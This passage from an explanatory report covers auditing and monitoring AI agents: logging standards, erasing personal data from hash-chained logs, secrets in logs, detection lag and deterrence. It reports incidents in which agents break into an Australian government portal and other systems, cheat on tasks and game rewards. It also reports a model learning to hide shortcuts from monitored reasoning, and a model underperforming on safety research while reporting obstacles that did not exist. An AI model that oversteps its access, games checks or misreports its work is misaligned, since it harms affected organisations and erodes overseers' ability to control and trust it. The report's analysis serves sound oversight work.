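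The IETF has more specific drafts. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* how agents can use existing methods to prove their identity and obtain permission. The same six engineers, whose employers include Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, later wrote a draft called AIMS for an IETF working group. It requires tamper-evident audit records, which Article 12 does not, but implementing the draft is voluntary and it creates no legal duty.

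Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, address the lack of an independent record to compare with an agent's log. In their design, the user's software records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and any tasks it delegates, and the outside service records the request it received. All three use a shared identifier, so a reviewer can follow a payment, for example, from the instruction to the bank. Separate records of permission changes let the reviewer reconstruct what the agent was authorized to do at any moment. The design also allows an agent's host computer to act as its recorder. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this makes collusion possible, and propose using an independent recorder or an outside append-only log to address it.

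| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970, AI logging | Final draft, at the approval stage since 28 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1, European logging standard | Under approval in late September 2026 |
| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed |
| AIMS | Working-group draft of September 2026 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft with an expiry date of 19 November 2026 |
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft that expires on 19 February 2027 |

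A buyer who wants tamper-evident logs before these documents are final has to put the requirement in the contract.

### Erasing a person from a log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data. The right has exceptions, for instance when the law requires the organisation to keep the data or when the organisation needs the data for a legal claim. If no exception applies, the organisation must erase the data, even though removing a person's email address from a hash-chained log breaks the chain.

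Logging only a hash of the address protects nobody, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. With the toy hash, anyone who tries "cole" gets 165 and can look for that number in the log. SHA-256 has the same weakness, even though nobody can reverse it. There are about 209 billion possible names of eight lower-case letters, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all at a known company's domain in three and a half minutes. A former colleague with the company's address book would need far less than a second. The same address also produces the same hash every time, so a reader can link all of a person's entries even before identifying them.

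The usual remedy is to add a salt, a random value that the logger joins to the data before hashing. In the toy version, the salt can be the starting total. With a salt of 412, "cole" gives 817 instead of 165. "Dana" also gives 817 with a salt of 417, as does every other name with some salt, so someone without the salt can learn nothing about the name from the number. With SHA-256 and a random 128-bit salt, trying every salt for a single address would take about 10^22 years at a billion hashes a second.

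The salt must be secret and different for each record. In password databases the salt often sits beside the hash, but here that would let a guesser include it in every attempt. The full procedure for the email to the press is as follows:

1. The logger generates a random salt s and an encryption key K for this record.
2. It computes c = H(s || d), where d is the personal data, such as the recipient's address.
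3. It writes c into the log entry, together with the time, the tool and the number of any approval, and adds the entry to the hash chain.
4. It encrypts s and d with K and puts the result in a separate store. K goes into a third system.
5. A reviewer with permission obtains K, decrypts s and d, and recomputes c. If it matches the log entry, the address is the one that the logger recorded.
6. If the recipient makes a valid request for erasure, the firm destroys every copy of K.

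The chain still verifies afterwards, because c hasn't changed. But nobody can decrypt the address, and nobody can test a guess at it, because the salt was encrypted with the same key.

Step 6 is the weak point. A backup of K keeps the data readable, just as a backup of an old key defeats Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. The records of the mail server, the model provider and any reviewer model may also contain the address in plain text. Erasing personal data from transcripts is harder still, because names can appear anywhere in free text and one document may mention dozens of people. If a single key protects the whole document, erasing one person's data also erases everyone else's.

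The log entry that remains after the key is deleted may not be anonymous either. It still shows that an agent sent an email at 15:40 on 6 March, and someone with another log from that minute may be able to identify the recipient. Data protection law may therefore still apply.

After the erasure, the log still proves that the agent sent an email at a certain time and that nobody has altered the entry. It no longer shows whether the recipient was outside the firm or whether an approval covered that address. Under Zhao's rules, a claim that the evidence showed to be false before the erasure may therefore become undecidable.

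Someone could invent an erasure request to hide an email, so a person outside the team that runs the agent should approve each deletion. Before deleting the recipient's address, the firm can also have an outside party check the email against the policy and sign the result. A later reader who trusts that party would then know that the email broke the policy without learning who received it.

### People who object to being recorded

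An agent's log also records what the people who work with it do. The March records show which employee clicked "confirm" and when, to the second. Over a year, the same log could show how long each employee takes to approve a request and what they ask the agent for help with. An employer could use this information to judge performance, and employees could reasonably object if the firm introduced the log to monitor software.

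The EU AI Act offers limited protection to people recorded in an agent's logs. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Neither duty requires consent. People who receive an agent's emails or are named in a client's papers may never learn that a log about them exists.

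Heavy recording can also defeat its purpose if employees switch to private AI accounts, where the firm has no transcripts. But logs can protect employees too. If the agent sent the email to the press by itself, a good log clears the person whose account it used.

Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and retention. For the March emails, those fields are the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the approval. The reviewer doesn't need the rest of the employee's conversation with the agent unless one of these fields reveals a problem. A firm could also replace employees' names with codes and let a reviewer look up a name only after finding a violation.

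### A store of secrets

An agent that reads a settings file may copy a password into its transcript, which then goes into the log. After a year, the log can hold passwords, access keys, contracts and medical details from every system the agent used, and an intruder who steals the log gets all of them. Unalterable storage makes this worse because nobody can remove a password from it, and every full backup of the log also contains the password.

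The best protection is to keep secrets out of the transcript. The harness can keep a password from the model by inserting it into the request after the model has written the tool call. If the agent finds a password by itself, a filter can remove it before the logger seals the entry, though a filter that searches for known patterns will miss unusual passwords. Any password that reaches the log needs replacing, and making passwords expire within an hour limits the damage when nobody notices that one was logged.

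Removing secrets from a log can also remove evidence. If the filter replaces every password with the same row of asterisks, a reviewer can't tell whether a password in an outgoing email is the one the agent read in the payroll folder. If the filter instead gives each secret its own consistent label, such as "secret 14", the reviewer can see the same label in the folder and the email, and detect the leak without knowing the password. A table matching labels to secrets is as sensitive as the secrets. The filter can avoid keeping one by computing each label from the secret with a message authentication code, whose key is stored outside the log.

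Reading the logs should leave a record too. A reviewer with access to every transcript can learn more about a firm than almost any employee knows, and an AI model that reads the logs has the same access. If the agent under review can also read them, it may find credentials that its own permissions don't give it.

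## What can still be done after late discovery

Someone who finds misconduct in a log weeks later may still be able to limit the damage. How much they can limit it depends largely on whether the harm is still growing.

### How harm depends on delay

The total harm from an agent's misconduct has two parts:

harm = F + r × L

F is the harm already done at the moment of the action, r is the harm added each day after that, and L is the detection lag in days. If the response is slow, L must also include the response time.

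When agents cheat on routine tasks, the harm continues until someone notices. The AI safety startup Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Suppose a firm's agents face 1,000 similar situations a day, and each case of cheating costs $100 to correct. At a rate of 4.1%, the firm loses $4,100 a day, or $123,000 if nobody notices for 30 days. With a model that cheats 0.8% of the time, the 30-day loss would be $24,000. The firm could keep the loss almost as low with the 4.1% model if it discovered and stopped the cheating within six days.

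The March email to the press is different because the harm was complete on delivery. If it did $50,000 of damage, the firm loses $50,000 whether it finds the email after a minute or after three months. Only a check before sending could have reduced the loss. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who had the full log took a median of 39 seconds per decision and refused 67.5% of violations. At $60 an hour, 39 seconds of a reviewer's time costs 65 cents. If one email in 10,000 would do $50,000 of damage, a check with that refusal rate prevents an average loss of $3.38 per email. The check saves more than it costs unless harmful emails are rarer than about one in 52,000, ignoring the cost of legitimate emails that people refuse by mistake.

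Many actions fall between these two cases because people can undo them for a limited time.

| Action | Effect of delay | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft in an internal folder | Little, until someone uses the draft | Later review |
| Deleting files with a 14-day backup | None for 14 days, then the loss is permanent | Review within 14 days |
| Making small overpayments repeatedly | The loss grows with each payment | Frequent review and a daily spending limit |
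| Making a large payment to a new account | The money may soon be beyond recall | Check before payment |
| Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | Little, because the file is already out | Check before sending |
| Deleting files without a backup | None, because the loss is immediate | Check before deletion |
| Switching off the log or an approval step | Every later action is unprotected | Check before the change |

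A better log can shorten the detection lag but can't reduce F, so the last four actions need a preventive control.

### What discovery can still achieve

Stopping a continuing harm prevents r of harm for every day it would have gone on. This requires both an alert and a working way to stop the agent. In an OpenAI incident, monitoring spotted within minutes that an agent had reached the internet, but the automatic stop failed and the agent continued for more than two hours, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, which cites Reuters and Bloomberg.

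An action can suddenly become irreversible, for example when a backup expires or a fraudster empties an account. Reversal also becomes more disruptive as people build on the result. Restoring a customer database to its state before an agent's error is easy the same evening, but three months later it would also erase three months of genuine changes.

A warning lets the people affected replace passwords, close security flaws and look for misuse. The later it comes, the less it helps, because others have had more time to exploit what the agent exposed.

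Establishing who was responsible is less urgent. If the records survive, investigators can still learn from them a year later who gave an agent its permissions, although the staff who knew why may have left or forgotten. It may be harder to agree on what the company should have done. After Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki, OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

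A firm can change an agent's permissions in minutes, but repairing the model takes longer. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company returned to an earlier copy of the model and lost only three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

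Training can make an unnoticed problem worse, as it did when OpenAI's training rewarded cheating. Fixing a fault benefits every later run, so it can be worth doing long after it is too late to reverse the fault's effects.

### The Australian government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When the agent couldn't get the data, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia.

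EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents, later tabled in parliament, that put it early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Australian date | Event | Days since access |
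|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has received word | 92 |

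OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Faster reading of the logs could have shortened only the first 54 days. At least 29 more days passed between OpenAI's own record and its email, and another five before the agency confirmed the flaw. The agency itself hadn't noticed the break-in, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into govt website*.

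The agent had read non-public files on the first day, and no later warning could undo that. But the flaw, which let anyone send the server instructions without a password, was still there when the agency checked 88 days later, so an earlier email would have shortened that exposure. Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network.

The warning was also incomplete. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. When OpenAI apologised on 29 September, it said the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). An agency that relied on the email alone would have had no reason to replace those credentials for another 19 days. OpenAI still said it had found no evidence of access to individual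 patient records.

### Whether the threat of an audit deters people

An audit that comes too late to prevent one offence may still discourage the next. Two studies of public spending measured this effect using random selection, which avoids the main weakness of ACFE's comparisons between companies.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain. Engineers measured theft by digging samples from the finished roads, independently estimating the cost of the materials and labour used, and comparing it with what each village had reported. The missing share of spending fell from about 28% to 19%.

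Inviting villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money had little effect on average. The audits also led officials to give more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Some officials may have switched to a benefit that was harder for auditors to challenge.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied Brazilian municipalities that the federal government chose by lottery for audits of their federal funds. They compared the corruption that auditors found in municipalities with and without an earlier audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. Using a model, they attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of legal and other consequences besides losing votes.

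Olken's effect is much larger. The drop of 8 percentage points he found is about 30% of the missing money, while the audits in Brazil reduced corruption by 8%. One likely reason is that the Indonesian officials knew their project would be audited, whereas a Brazilian mayor who had been through one audit knew only that another was possible.

### Whether it deters an agent

The Brazilian result depends on officials who remember the last audit and have something to lose. An agent usually starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, and it has no wages or freedom to lose. Retraining the model after an audit may change its behaviour, but this is closer to repair than to deterrence.

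A firm can easily announce an audit beforehand, as in Indonesia, by writing in the agent's instructions that someone will compare its log with the mail server's records. Models learn from human writing and from graded tasks, so such a notice could well affect what they do. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's model of that name wrote in one test that it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI if it sabotaged a program. This resembles a fear of exposure, but a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. A model that behaves well because it expects to be checked may also behave worse when it thinks no one will look.

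The notice could backfire, because a model trained to earn points may treat a notice about checking as a sign that there are points to earn. In August 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but that researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

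A firm could investigate the question for its own agents by repeating Olken's experiment. It would add the notice to a random half of runs and measure misconduct from records the agent can't influence, as Olken's engineers did with the roads. If agents cheat in 4.1% of runs, the firm would need about 3,300 runs in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a proportional reduction as large as Olken's. A large fleet could complete that many runs in less than a day.

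### Deterring the people who deploy agents

The people and firms that run agents can lose money, customers and jobs, so the two studies apply to them much more directly. The threat of such losses is credible only if an outsider can obtain the records, so a log that only the firm can read does little to deter it.

The consequences in the Australian case have so far been mainly political. OpenAI apologised, promised the agencies technical support, and agreed to send an executive to a parliamentary committee. The government set up a taskforce to examine the legal position, including what it means for an agent to gain access "in an unintended way", a phrase that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) quotes from the deputy prime minister. The government may also introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician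 at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against unauthorised access.

Penalties could also discourage firms from searching their own records, since a search might bring them only trouble. OpenAI discovered the break-in through its own review, without which Services Australia might never have learned of it. Regulators could avoid discouraging searches by being more lenient with firms that find and promptly report an incident than with firms that report late or never look. Under such a rule, the 29 days before OpenAI's email would count against the company more than the 54 days before its record.

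### Training on what reviewers find

Developers want to use the misconduct they find to improve the next model, most directly by lowering the reward for any training run that a monitor flags. Training then favours any behaviour that avoids the flag. The model may learn to stop cheating, but if the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, the model may instead learn to cheat without writing about it.

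Google saw this happen in a small training run, unconnected with any released model, when it mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The safety report accompanying *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

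A reviewer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

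Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. It found that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, had already warned that this reasoning might be a fragile source of evidence and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

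Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but it does use their findings to harden its systems. Thezvi thinks strategies like this don't seem to have put enough pressure on models to make their reasoning much harder to monitor, though he thinks monitoring it is getting harder for other reasons.

Developers can act on findings without penalising what a model writes, by removing the tasks that reward cheating, fixing the flaw that made it possible, or tightening the agent's permissions. For instance, CyberScoop reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave a model without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The task was impossible as written, and the model began looking for a way around the restriction. Correcting that task removes the incentive to get around the restriction and leaves the model's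 reasoning intact as evidence. Developers can also keep one monitor out of training and use it only to measure the result. After any retraining, they need to retest their monitors because detection rates measured on the old model may no longer apply.

### Whether later review is too slow for agents

The portal break-in took about an hour at most, so even an hourly review could have come too late to prevent it. Agents can also share discoveries and combine stolen passwords with software flaws without a person directing them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that preventing another such breach depends on monitoring in real time or close to it.

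The case for monitoring agents live gets stronger as monitoring gets cheaper. A reviewer model that can detect an attack in a stored transcript can often detect the same attack while the agent is still working, so a firm that can afford to read every log the next morning should consider reading them live, at least for actions it can't undo.

A live check can block only what somebody thought to look for. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of how its researchers noticed the model adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

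No preventive control would have helped much, because an agent is allowed to abandon a solution. The pattern became clear only when OpenAI compared matched tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. OpenAI has no evidence that the model did this strategically. The case supports comparing many finished runs but offers less support for automated log review, since people noticed the problem first.

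The objection about speed is right for irreversible actions, and finding new kinds of faults does not answer it. But even a slow review can prevent large losses when a fault is continuing. If the cheating that costs $4,100 a day goes unnoticed for 83 days, the firm loses about $340,000. If the cheating would otherwise have continued for the rest of the year, finding it then and fixing the fault immediately still saves almost $1.2 million.
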